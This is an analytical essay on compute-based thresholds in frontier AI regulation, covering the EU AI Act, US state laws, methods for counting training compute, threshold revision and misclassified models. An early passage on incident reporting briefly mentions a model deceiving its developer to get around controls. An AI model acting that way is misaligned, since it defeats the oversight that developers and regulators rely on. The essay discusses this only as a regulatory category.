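| Incident reports (states) | The deadline and the definition of an incident | In some cases, whether an event has increased catastrophic risk |
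| Independent audit (Illinois) | Frequency, independence of the auditor, publication | The framework that the auditor checks |
| Risk framework (states) | Ten subjects, publication, yearly review | Which capabilities are dangerous and which safeguards to apply |
| Evaluation and mitigation (EU) | That the developer must do both | In the first instance, how serious the risks are and what would reduce them enough |

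Notification best fits the idea of a default, because the developer files the same information whether it considers its model harmless or dangerous. But the regulator learns only that the model or its developer exists, and notification doesn't make the model safer.

Incident reports depend almost as little on the developer's judgment. Most incidents listed in the state laws involve death, injury or other harm that has already happened, so a developer can't easily claim that they don't count. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The developer has to report this only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", so it must first assess the risk. Such deception is also the listed incident most likely to give a warning before anyone is hurt.

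The Illinois audit looks like the strongest fixed duty, since a developer cannot skip it or choose an auditor in which it has a financial stake. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, including whether it has followed its own framework. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls and may recommend improvements. But the act does not require the auditor to repeat the risk assessment or judge whether the framework's danger levels are sensible, so the audit can detect a breach of the framework more easily than a framework that is too lax.

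The framework itself depends most on self-assessment. Suppose two large developers in California have equally capable models. One developer's framework requires strict safeguards once a model can give useful help to a trained biologist working on a pathogen, while the other's requires them only once a model can guide a beginner through the whole process. If the models can help the biologist but can't guide the beginner, only the first developer has to apply the safeguards. Both comply with SB 53 as long as they cover the required subjects, follow their own documents and describe them honestly. Because the law penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework, a vague or undemanding framework is legally safer. Publication reduces this incentive somewhat, since critics and customers can compare frameworks, but they have no power to reject one.

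The EU gives developers less freedom because it makes mitigating systemic risks a legal duty. The Commission can therefore dispute whether a developer has done enough, even if the developer kept every promise it made. But the developer still produces the first estimate of the risk, and the Commission has to start from that estimate, usually with less information about the model than the developer has.

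The counterpart to these duties in bank regulation is the second pillar of the Basel framework, not the standardized approach. Since Basel II, the second pillar has required banks, including those on the standardized approach, to assess their own capital needs, and supervisors review the result. The regulator also sets a minimum in advance, so a bank that judges its risks too favorably still holds at least that much capital. The AI laws require self-assessment but set no such minimum. A developer that underestimates the danger of its model must still notify, publish and report, but no preset safeguard applies in the meantime.

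In most cases, crossing a compute threshold triggers a self-assessment by the developer, whereas a risk weight would replace that assessment. A true default would have to attach specific safeguards to a class of models, such as a required level of security against theft.

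## How training compute is counted

Every compute threshold depends on a number that the developer calculates. The two common methods, one based on the model's design and the other on the chips that trained it, both give only an approximation. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain both in *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, as part of an expert group whose advice the Commission used for its guidelines.

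### Counting from the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The parameter method multiplies the number of training tokens by the work that each token requires:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens.

The 6 comes from the two halves of a training step. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. In the backward pass, the training process works out how to reduce the prediction error, which takes two calculations per parameter. One finds how the parameter should change, and the other carries the error back to earlier parts of the model. Each needs a multiplication and an addition, so the backward pass takes four operations and the whole step takes six.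 If a developer freezes a parameter, the first of these calculations is not needed and the step takes only four.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The simple formula leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others, whose compute grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues also give a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, which includes attention. The simple figure is only about 6% lower because most of the training texts were around 8,000 tokens long, and only about 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens. Both figures are about four times the EU threshold.

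N counts only active parameters. This matters for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose such a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token, and trains on 10 trillion tokens. The correct count is 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold. Using all 600 billion parameters would give 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above it.

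Less convincingly, Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of 6 could fall to about 0.16 for models that store each parameter in a single bit, which would reduce a training run of Llama's size to about 10^24 operations. But they derive the 0.16 from energy savings, and the threshold is measured in operations. The suggestion also conflicts with their own advice to count all operations equally, whatever the numerical precision. The Commission's guidelines give the same advice.

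### Counting from the chips

The hardware method ignores the model's design and multiplies four quantities:

C = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. It is typically between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for the results of other calculations.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. At an assumed utilization of 40%, the cluster would perform about 6.5 × 10^18 operations per second and take about 68 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The developer can measure its utilization, but an outsider who knows only the chips and the dates has to guess it. Estimates can differ threefold within the typical range of utilization alone.

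Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough information to use both, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They also cite earlier work in which the methods agreed within a factor of two, even when the researchers had to guess some of the inputs.

Some researchers prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique, and doesn't require developers to reveal a model's architecture or the size of its dataset, which they often treat as trade secrets. But it can't easily separate operations that count from those that don't when both run on the same chips. It also misses computation on another company's hardware, such as when a developer pays to use a rival's model.

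Despite this preference, the study recommends that developers report both estimates and that the regulator use an average. The main text specifies the geometric mean, while the annex specifies the harmonic mean, which is a little lower whenever the estimates differ. For estimates of 7.5 × 10^24 and 1.35 × 10^25, the geometric mean is just above the EU threshold and the harmonic mean is just below it.

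The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a developer use any method it believes is accurate within 30% of the reported figure, as long as it documents its assumptions. They don't adopt dual reporting. An honest estimate of 9 × 10^24 could therefore belong to a model that actually used 1.17 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues argue that errors of this size matter little because thresholds work on the scale of factors of ten. That is true for Llama, but a small error can decide whether the duties apply to a model near the threshold.

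### What "cumulative" includes

The EU threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used for training, so applying it requires deciding which computations count toward a model's total. The European Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Sources give different dates for the current version of the guidelines. The European Commission's own page dates them to July 18, 2025, while the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives April 28 and July 18, 2026. The 2026 dates are probably mistakes and not evidence of a revision, because the second is exactly a year after the Commission's date and the firm describes the same 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models. The July 2025 text is the safest to use, although a later amendment remains possible.

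Erben and colleagues propose an "inclusive" rule that counts a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. The Commission's rule is broader and covers all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It follows a recital in the AI Act's explanatory introduction that mentions the generation of synthetic data, which is training data produced by an AI model.

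| Computation | Erben and colleagues | Commission guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) | Counted | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning, including the model's own attempts | Counted | Counted under the general rule |
| Generating reusable synthetic data | Not counted | Counted, including discarded samples, unless the data is publicly accessible |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | Not counted | Not counted |
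| Merging separately trained models | Shared training counted once, separate training added | Training of all the combined parameters counted |
| Failed experiments | Not counted | Not counted if they contribute only lessons for the developer's staff |

Counting only the parameter updates would be misleading for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from the results. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and only about 10^11 to train on it. Counting the updates alone would miss more than 99% of the computation.

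Synthetic data causes the largest disagreement. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 operations. Three trillion of those tokens are synthetic, selected as the best tenth of 30 trillion generated by another model of the same size. Generating text requires only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter per token, so the 30 trillion tokens took another 6 × 10^24 operations. Under the study's rule, the total stays at 6 × 10^24. Unless the synthetic data is publicly accessible, the guidelines also count the operations used to generate it, which brings the total to 1.2 × 10^25 and puts the model over the threshold.

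Erben and colleagues exclude synthetic data from the count because a developer can reuse it for other models, and because an auditor can hardly tell which texts in a dataset are synthetic or how many samples the developer rejected for each one it kept. These are good practical reasons, but the study acknowledges that the recital supports counting it. The Commission's rule is therefore closer to the law, though harder to check.

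In distillation, a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Neither rule counts the computation that trained the larger model, so a capable model can have a low count. Under the study's rule, a developer does count the computation used to run the larger model to produce training signals for the smaller one.

Another disagreement is over how to count merged models. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into one mixture-of-experts model, the guidelines appear to require counting all ten, for a total of 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model's compute, here 10^25, arguing that combining models mostly draws on abilities they already have. They admit that developers could exploit this rule to hide compute.

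Under the study's proposal, developers would also not have to track minor steps in detail if these add up to less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asks them to. The study estimates that one round of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B took only about 1% as much compute as its initial training. But for DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model trained to reason through problems, the later stages took about 20%. The exemption may therefore become less useful as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning.

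### When another firm modifies the model

The European Commission treats a firm that modifies someone else's model as the developer of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This threshold is an indicative criterion for whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rule doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later work on the model counts as part of the same model.

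The limit is relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If a firm can't be expected to know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. A modification that takes 5 × 10^24 operations would stay below the limit for Llama but exceed it for a systemic-risk model whose training compute is unknown.

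Under the basic duties, a firm over the limit has to document only its own changes and data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes the modified one does too, so the firm must notify the Commission and meet the heavier duties. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the limit at present.

The rule seems to leave a gap just below the EU threshold. Suppose one firm trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and a second firm trains it further with 2.4 × 10^24. The total of 1.04 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold, but the first firm never crossed it and the second used less than a third of the original training compute. The wording of the guidelines doesn't make it clear that either firm has to notify anyone. Erben and colleagues would require notification once it is reasonably certain that the combined total will exceed the threshold.

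### When a developer must notify

Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Developers usually learn this before the model meets the threshold, since the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep monitoring compute throughout the model's development. A notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the developer reached it.

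Erben and colleagues compare six possible times for a developer to notify the regulator. Three to twelve months before training, the developer is still planning its infrastructure and can only guess the total compute. After training, the figure is certain, but the regulator can no longer prepare. They favor the point at which the developer has settled the model's configuration and committed the chips, normally between a few days and two weeks before training, though they suggest three to four weeks in their summary. The regulator then gets a reliable estimate but has no trained model to test. Continuous training, in which a developer keeps updating the same model, may not have such a point. In that case, they suggest that the developer notify the regulator when it commits to a plan that would cross the threshold within a set period.

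### Checking the number

The easiest check is to compare the two methods. The Commission can ask a developer for the inputs to each, and can also estimate chip use from the electricity consumed in training. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so this check can't settle a case close to the threshold. It also relies on information from the developer, who could falsify all the inputs consistently.

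Cloud companies' usage records are independent evidence of training compute, but they give only an upper limit, because the customer may have used some of the chips for other work. A developer could also split a run between several cloud companies or use its own data center. About three-quarters of data centers are outside Europe, where the Commission would need help from other governments to get the records.

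Undeclared training runs are harder to find. A regulator could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must do to prevent money laundering, or keep a register of large computing clusters. It could also look for models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute, although better training methods could also explain this. Employees could report violations, and EU law already protects them from retaliation. Chips that securely log their own work would provide much stronger evidence, but they aren't available yet. For now, much of the deterrent comes from fines, which can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

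The inputs to a bank's standardized calculation are easier to check than a developer's count of training compute. An independent auditor examines the bank's accounts, which record the amount of each loan, and the borrower has its own record of the debt. The auditor may not check whether the bank chose the right risk weight, but a supervisor can look up the rating or property valuation behind it. A developer's accounts may show what it spent on chips and electricity, but the developer doesn't have to break that spending down by model. When a developer trains on its own chips, no other party has a matching record of the run.

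## Where to set a compute threshold and when to move it

A compute threshold can mark a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a beginner make a pathogen, or it can mark the current frontier, so that it always covers the most advanced models. Regulators have to choose, because the first kind of threshold has to fall over time and the second has to rise. Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, while the largest training runs keep growing.

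### How fast the targets move apart

Suppose the largest training run today uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP and this figure grows fivefold a year. Suppose also that efficiency improves threefold a year, so a given capability needs a third as much compute as it did the year before. Both rates are illustrative but close to published estimates.

| Years from now | Largest training run (FLOP) | Compute for a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today |
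|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

The largest training run initially uses twice the compute that the capability needs, and by the third year it uses 6,750 times what the capability then needs. A threshold left at 10^25 FLOP would by then be 27 times too high to catch every model with the original capability. It would also no longer single out frontier models, because it would cover models that used 1/250 of the frontier's compute. If the regulator instead lowered the threshold to keep catching the original capability, the threshold would reach 10^23 FLOP after a little over four years. That is the Commission's indicator for a general-purpose model, so the EU's systemic-risk class would cover nearly all such models.

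The growth of training compute is the better known of the two rates. Erben and colleagues estimate that it was four- to fivefold a year for notable models between 2018 and 2024, and say that most of it now comes from using more chips. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) looks at total compute instead of single runs. In the database it uses, kept by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models, total annual training compute grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. A separate forecast, based on chip supply and data-center construction, had all AI computing growing only 3.4-fold a year. Kumar and Manning gave the forecast three times as much weight as the historical rate, which they acknowledge is a subjective choice, and arrived at a central estimate of 4.1-fold.

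Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure than the growth of training runs. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. After three years, a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today could need anywhere from 6.8 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a 25-fold range. By contrast, if the largest training run grew fourfold a year instead of fivefold, it would be about half as large after three years. Better evidence on efficiency would require training large models repeatedly with one improvement removed at a time. Erben and colleagues consider this prohibitively expensive at the frontier, but ask whether regulators could fund a few such experiments. Without them,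 a regulator who wants a threshold to follow a fixed capability has to rely on the less certain of the two rates.

### Which target to follow

The argument for a fixed capability is that a model's danger doesn't depend on what other models can do. A model that can help a beginner make a pathogen doesn't become safer when a competitor releases a more capable one. California's definition of catastrophic risk likewise uses limits for deaths and damage that don't change as frontier models improve.

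Erben and colleagues prefer to set the threshold at the frontier. New capabilities tend to appear there first, so evaluating frontier models shows a regulator what smaller models will be able to do later. Society can also adapt to a capability, partly by using other AI models for defense. Lowering the threshold would cover many older models, which the regulator would have to exclude by another test, such as the date of development. Erben and colleagues would handle the spread of older capabilities through other rules and lower the threshold only as a last resort.

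The point about adaptation is stronger for some risks than for others. Software companies can often fix a flaw within days of a model finding it, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. I think it is still more workable for a compute threshold to track the frontier than a fixed capability, mainly because no one can measure efficiency well enough to lower the threshold as that capability requires less compute. But a threshold that tracks the frontier can't be the main protection against a dangerous capability once developers can reach it with little compute.

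The EU AI Act also mostly ties its threshold to the frontier. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Its clause on updating the threshold is less clear. Article 51, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the figure when developments such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make this necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". Better algorithms are normally a reason to lower a threshold, but better hardware is a reason to raise it because it makes larger runs affordable.

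A compute threshold can track the frontier only while the largest runs produce the most capable models. In one of two possible failures that Erben and colleagues describe, efficiency starts to improve faster than compute grows, and the threshold has to come down. I would put the problem slightly differently, because if all developers share the same improvements, the largest runs will still produce the best models, however fast efficiency improves. The threshold fails if one developer finds a much better method, keeps it secret and reaches the frontier with a run too small to require reporting.

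Developers could stop training larger base models and instead improve existing ones with additional training that uses little compute. Capabilities could then advance a long way while the compute count hardly changed, and no compute threshold would separate frontier models from the rest. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2025.

### How many models a threshold covers

By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 FLOP and two had used more than 10^26, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Kumar and Manning. To forecast later years, Kumar and Manning projected the total compute available for AI. They assumed that training released models would take 40% of it in 2025 and 2026 and 30% afterwards, with the rest going to experiments and to running models for users. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen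 from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest run took about 90% of the total. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first three columns count all models released by the end of the year, and the last counts only that year's new models.

| Year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
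|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020–2023, and their intervals contained every count they checked. This is a fairly weak test because they had fitted the method to data from those same years, though they regard the result as considerable evidence for the forecasts. Their estimate of 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 is more reassuring, since Epoch AI had found 24. However, Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest run to match the real one.

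One of the assumptions that most affects the forecasts is the largest run's share of the year's training compute, which ranges mainly from 5% to 50%. At 50%, at most two developers could carry out a run of that size, while at 5% up to twenty could. The forecasts therefore depend on how many companies stay near the frontier, which depends on business as much as technology.

The number of models subject to the EU's duties could be lower than these figures, because some models are never offered in Europe and the rules may not cover image and video generators. It could also be higher, because Epoch AI's database leaves out less prominent models and because a firm that modifies someone else's model can take on duties of its own.

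Erben and colleagues also used Epoch AI data to forecast how many models would be above 10^25 at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their estimates range from 25 to 2,007 models. The low end was already below Epoch AI's count for April 2025, and the high end is about 17 times Kumar and Manning's upper figure for the end of 2026. A regulator could hardly plan its staffing on a range this wide.

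The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act. Independent experts chaired the drafting of its part on systemic risk, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025). In an accompanying statement, the chairs wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk duties. Fifteen providers could easily release 77 models between them, but the chairs also warned that the threshold might soon fail to single out the most advanced models, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years.

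### The proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that the lower threshold would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a threshold should cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, roughly. The change would also match the EU threshold to the one in the American state laws.

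A single increase in the threshold wouldn't be enough for long. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 24 models will be above 10^26 by the end of 2026, already more than the target, and 47 by the end of 2027, about as many as were expected above 10^25 at the end of 2025. A tenfold increase would therefore offset about two years of growth in the number of models, so the procedure for the next increase matters more than whether the figure is 10^26 now.

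Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year. Each review would look at the number of models covered, the capability gains in recent models and the evidence on efficiency. Because training compute roughly doubles in six months, the regulator would have to set the figure for the end of the period and not for its beginning. Training runs often take two to six months, so a developer could start below the threshold and find that the rules had changed before it finished. To avoid this, the regulator could publish a non-binding range for future thresholds. (The Basel Committee, by contrast, has gone more than a decade between revisions of its standardized weights.)

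The reviews would also use evaluation results. If evaluators kept finding that the covered models posed little risk, the threshold would be too low. This resembles the Basel Committee's instruction to check mortgage risk weights against actual defaults, but the evidence is much weaker because defaults are recorded events, whereas evaluators who find no danger may have missed it.

Developers can time their training runs and announcements around fixed review dates. Partly for this reason, the study's main text favors continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, with emergency changes after a breakthrough and perhaps a minimum period between ordinary changes. The EU already has some of the expertise for this. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises on how to classify general-purpose models, according to the European Commission.

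Changing the compute threshold may not be enough. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, advises policymakers to create ways of replacing the metric itself as well as updating its value. The AI Act partly does this, because Article 51 lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators as well as change the threshold. If models began to gain most of their capabilities from additional training that uses little compute, this power would be more useful than any new compute figure.

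### Thresholds relative to the largest run

A regulator could define the threshold as a fraction of the largest training run to date instead of revising a number by hand. Kumar and Manning describe a version that the regulator would reset every three months. If the largest run at the start of the quarter used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the duties would apply to any model trained in that quarter with at least a tenth as much, or 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

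The main advantage of setting the threshold as a fraction of the largest training run is a steady workload for the regulator. A threshold at a tenth of the largest run would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028. A threshold at about a third would cover 6 to 8, and one at about 3% would cover 20 to 24. The regulator could therefore choose the fraction to match its staff. These estimates are quite uncertain, though. For a tenth of the largest run, the 90% intervals range from 6 to 35 models a year.

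Erben and colleagues object that a moving threshold makes planning harder for developers. This seems overstated, because the largest run to date can only grow, so the threshold can never fall. A developer who plans to stay below today's threshold will also be below next year's. The uncertainty is mostly whether the developer of a model just above the threshold will still have duties when training ends.

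Their other objections are more serious. The threshold depends on information from the leading developers, and one of them could announce an enormous run to lift the threshold above its own smaller models. Even without manipulation, if one company trained a model with ten times as much compute as anyone before it, the threshold would rise tenfold overnight, and every other developer might fall below it. Erben and colleagues suggest using the overall trend among frontier models instead, which would be less sensitive to one company, but neither version accounts for efficiency.

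A relative threshold also needs a rule for models that fall below it when it rises. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP when the threshold is 5 × 10^25. A year later, the largest run is five times as big and the threshold has risen to 2.5 × 10^26. If the duties end then, the model is no longer covered even though it is no safer and may have many more users. Mehta's measure of compute at risk has the same flaw. The regulator could keep existing models covered for as long as they are on the market, but the number of covered models would then keep rising and the workload would no longer be steady.

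### The costs of a line that is too low or too high

When the threshold is too low, developers must do a lot of work on models that pose little risk. The Code of Practice commits them to a full risk assessment before they release each covered model. They must identify the systemic risks, analyze each one, decide whether it is acceptable and, if not, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. A large company can do this work more easily than a small developer or a research institution, although the Code allows simpler compliance for smaller firms. Some developers may decide not to offer a model in Europe.

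A lower threshold also means more work for the regulator. The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to a New York Times report summarized by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The chairs of the Code had called for 100. If all 77 of the models forecast for the end of 2026 fell under the Act, each member of the unit would have about two models to oversee. If the Act covered only the 24 models above 10^26, there would be one or two people for each model.

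The same regulator also supervises other developers of general-purpose AI, which have lighter duties. On August 29, 2026, it sent its first formal requests for information, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports. One set, about training data and copyright, went to more than 30 companies.

A threshold that is too high lets a dangerous model through without an assessment. Erben and colleagues think the EU threshold doesn't have to be perfect, because the Commission can also designate models below it. But the Commission has to find those models first, and their developers have no duty to notify it. Raising the threshold would give the evaluators more time for each model but less information about the models they might want to designate.

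Kumar and Manning suggest either narrowing the scope of the rules or keeping it broad while making duties lighter for less risky models and hiring more staff. One way to lighten the duties would be to keep notification at 10^25 and require evaluations only from 10^26. The AI Act attaches both duties to the same class of models, so this would probably require amending it. The change would also be closer to Basel's graduated weights than the present arrangement is.

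Supervisors have much less of a capacity problem under Basel's standardized approach, because they don't have to examine each loan. The EU threshold leads to an individual assessment of each model, so the number of assessors limits how many models it can cover. Preset safeguards would ease that limit, because developers could apply them without waiting for anyone's judgment. But developers whose models turn out to be harmless would then bear the burden of unnecessary safeguards.

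### Why the EU threshold is still 10^25

The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, which it adopts itself and which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It doesn't appear to have done so by autumn 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act that entered into force on July 27, 2026, could also have changed the threshold. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated, says the law dealt with implementation problems such as missing technical standards. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the law's most significant change as the later start of the rules for high-risk systems, a separate category that depends on how people use AI.

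In July 2025, France and Germany wanted to raise the EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models to reduce the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), an article for the news service MLex. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising the threshold, along with a way for developers to contest their classification. The Commission planned to brief the member states that September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

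The chairs of the Code want the Commission to combine an updated threshold with a fast procedure for contesting the presumption, thresholds based on capabilities, and a public statement that enforcement will concentrate on risks specific to the frontier. That statement would narrow the duties in practice without changing the compute threshold.

Little seems to have followed. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months. In September, Bertin Martens of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, was still calling for a review. He told a Taiwanese news agency that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 in the next few years and that nobody knew how the Commission would supervise them (United Daily News, 2026). His colleague Mario Mariniello argued in the same report that broadly relaxing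 the AI Act would weaken it without fixing its faults, and that companies are troubled far more by uncertainty than by regulation.

Opposition to a higher threshold may grow. Uuk reports that after a series of AI hacking incidents in the summer of 2026, the German lawmaker Axel Voss accused the Commission of failing to keep pace and criticized its enforcement of the Act. Amid such criticism, raising the threshold to 10^26 could look like a retreat, even if the purpose were to let 40 people concentrate on the most capable models. The increase would for now satisfy France and Germany, which want relief for their own companies, and the chairs, who want closer attention to the frontier. But these supporters could disagree once a European company trains a model above the new threshold.

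## Which models a compute threshold misclassifies

Any compute threshold will misclassify some models, either by missing one that deserves scrutiny or by capturing one that doesn't. Counting these errors requires a standard for which models deserve scrutiny. Under the EU AI Act, the standard is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is easier to apply than a standard based on danger, because nobody has a record of which models would have caused a catastrophe.

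### Capable models below the threshold

The best-known miss is R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it on an earlier model, V3, which uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The parameter method gives V3's training compute:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

R1's additional training brings the total to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 40% of the EU threshold and 4% of the American ones. Yet Bommasani and colleagues listed R1 among the noteworthy frontier models of March 2025, together with OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B very probably falls below the EU threshold too, because a model with 32 billion parameters would need about 52 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than three times as many as Llama 3.1 405B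 was trained on.

More such models are likely. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, from policy analyst Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that startups, universities and most Chinese developers have little compute and therefore a strong incentive to use it efficiently. Many of them publish their improvements for anyone to copy. American export controls on chips strengthen this incentive for Chinese developers, encouraging them to build the kind of model that a compute threshold misses.

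Compute thresholds miss specialized biological models for a different reason. Some of these models are trained on biological sequence data, such as the order of the building blocks in DNA, and could in principle help someone design a pathogen. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the AI developer Cohere, notes that President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for them, a thousand times lower than its general one. That threshold ended when the order was revoked. The EU and California rules cover only general-purpose models, so a model that can only design proteins has no frontier duties, however much compute it used. Lowering the general threshold wouldn't change this. A regulator would need a separate threshold for biological models, much as Basel's standardized approach has separate weights for mortgages and company loans.

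### Unremarkable models above the threshold

Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times the EU's threshold when Meta trained it in 2024. By March 2025, the Meta model on Bommasani and colleagues' list was Llama 3.3, which has only 70 billion parameters. If Meta trained it on as many tokens as the larger model, it used about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU threshold would then have captured the model that was no longer on the list and missed the one that had replaced it. (The list gives examples and doesn't rank models by capability or danger, so this is suggestive rather than conclusive.)

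Capturing models needlessly will probably become the more common error. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, only about one in eleven of the models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028 will have been released that year and trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Above 10^26 FLOP, the share would be almost one in five. Both forecasts count every model ever released, even those since withdrawn, so a regulator's list would be shorter.

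### A better model with less compute

Ranking by compute can also put one company's models in the wrong order. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, released half a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, which follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, who believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Each earlier GPT generation was about a hundred times larger than the last, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for its initial training alone.

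Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more total compute, including experiments, to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. But experiments that only teach the staff something don't count toward the EU threshold, so a model's official total can be lower than its predecessor's even if developing it took more compute.

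Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had learned to scale up post-training productively. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but outsiders can't check the forecast without a compute figure from the company, and neither EU nor Californian law requires developers to publish one. The evidence on 2026 models is therefore mostly about the general trend. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that developers were still training larger models and getting better performance from them, while a growing share of the gains came from techniques applied after initial training.

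### Capability added at run time

One of those techniques, which needs no further training, is to let a model compute for longer on each task, for example by having it write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Training thresholds don't count this computation, called inference. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that more inference could break the whole approach of governing AI through training compute.

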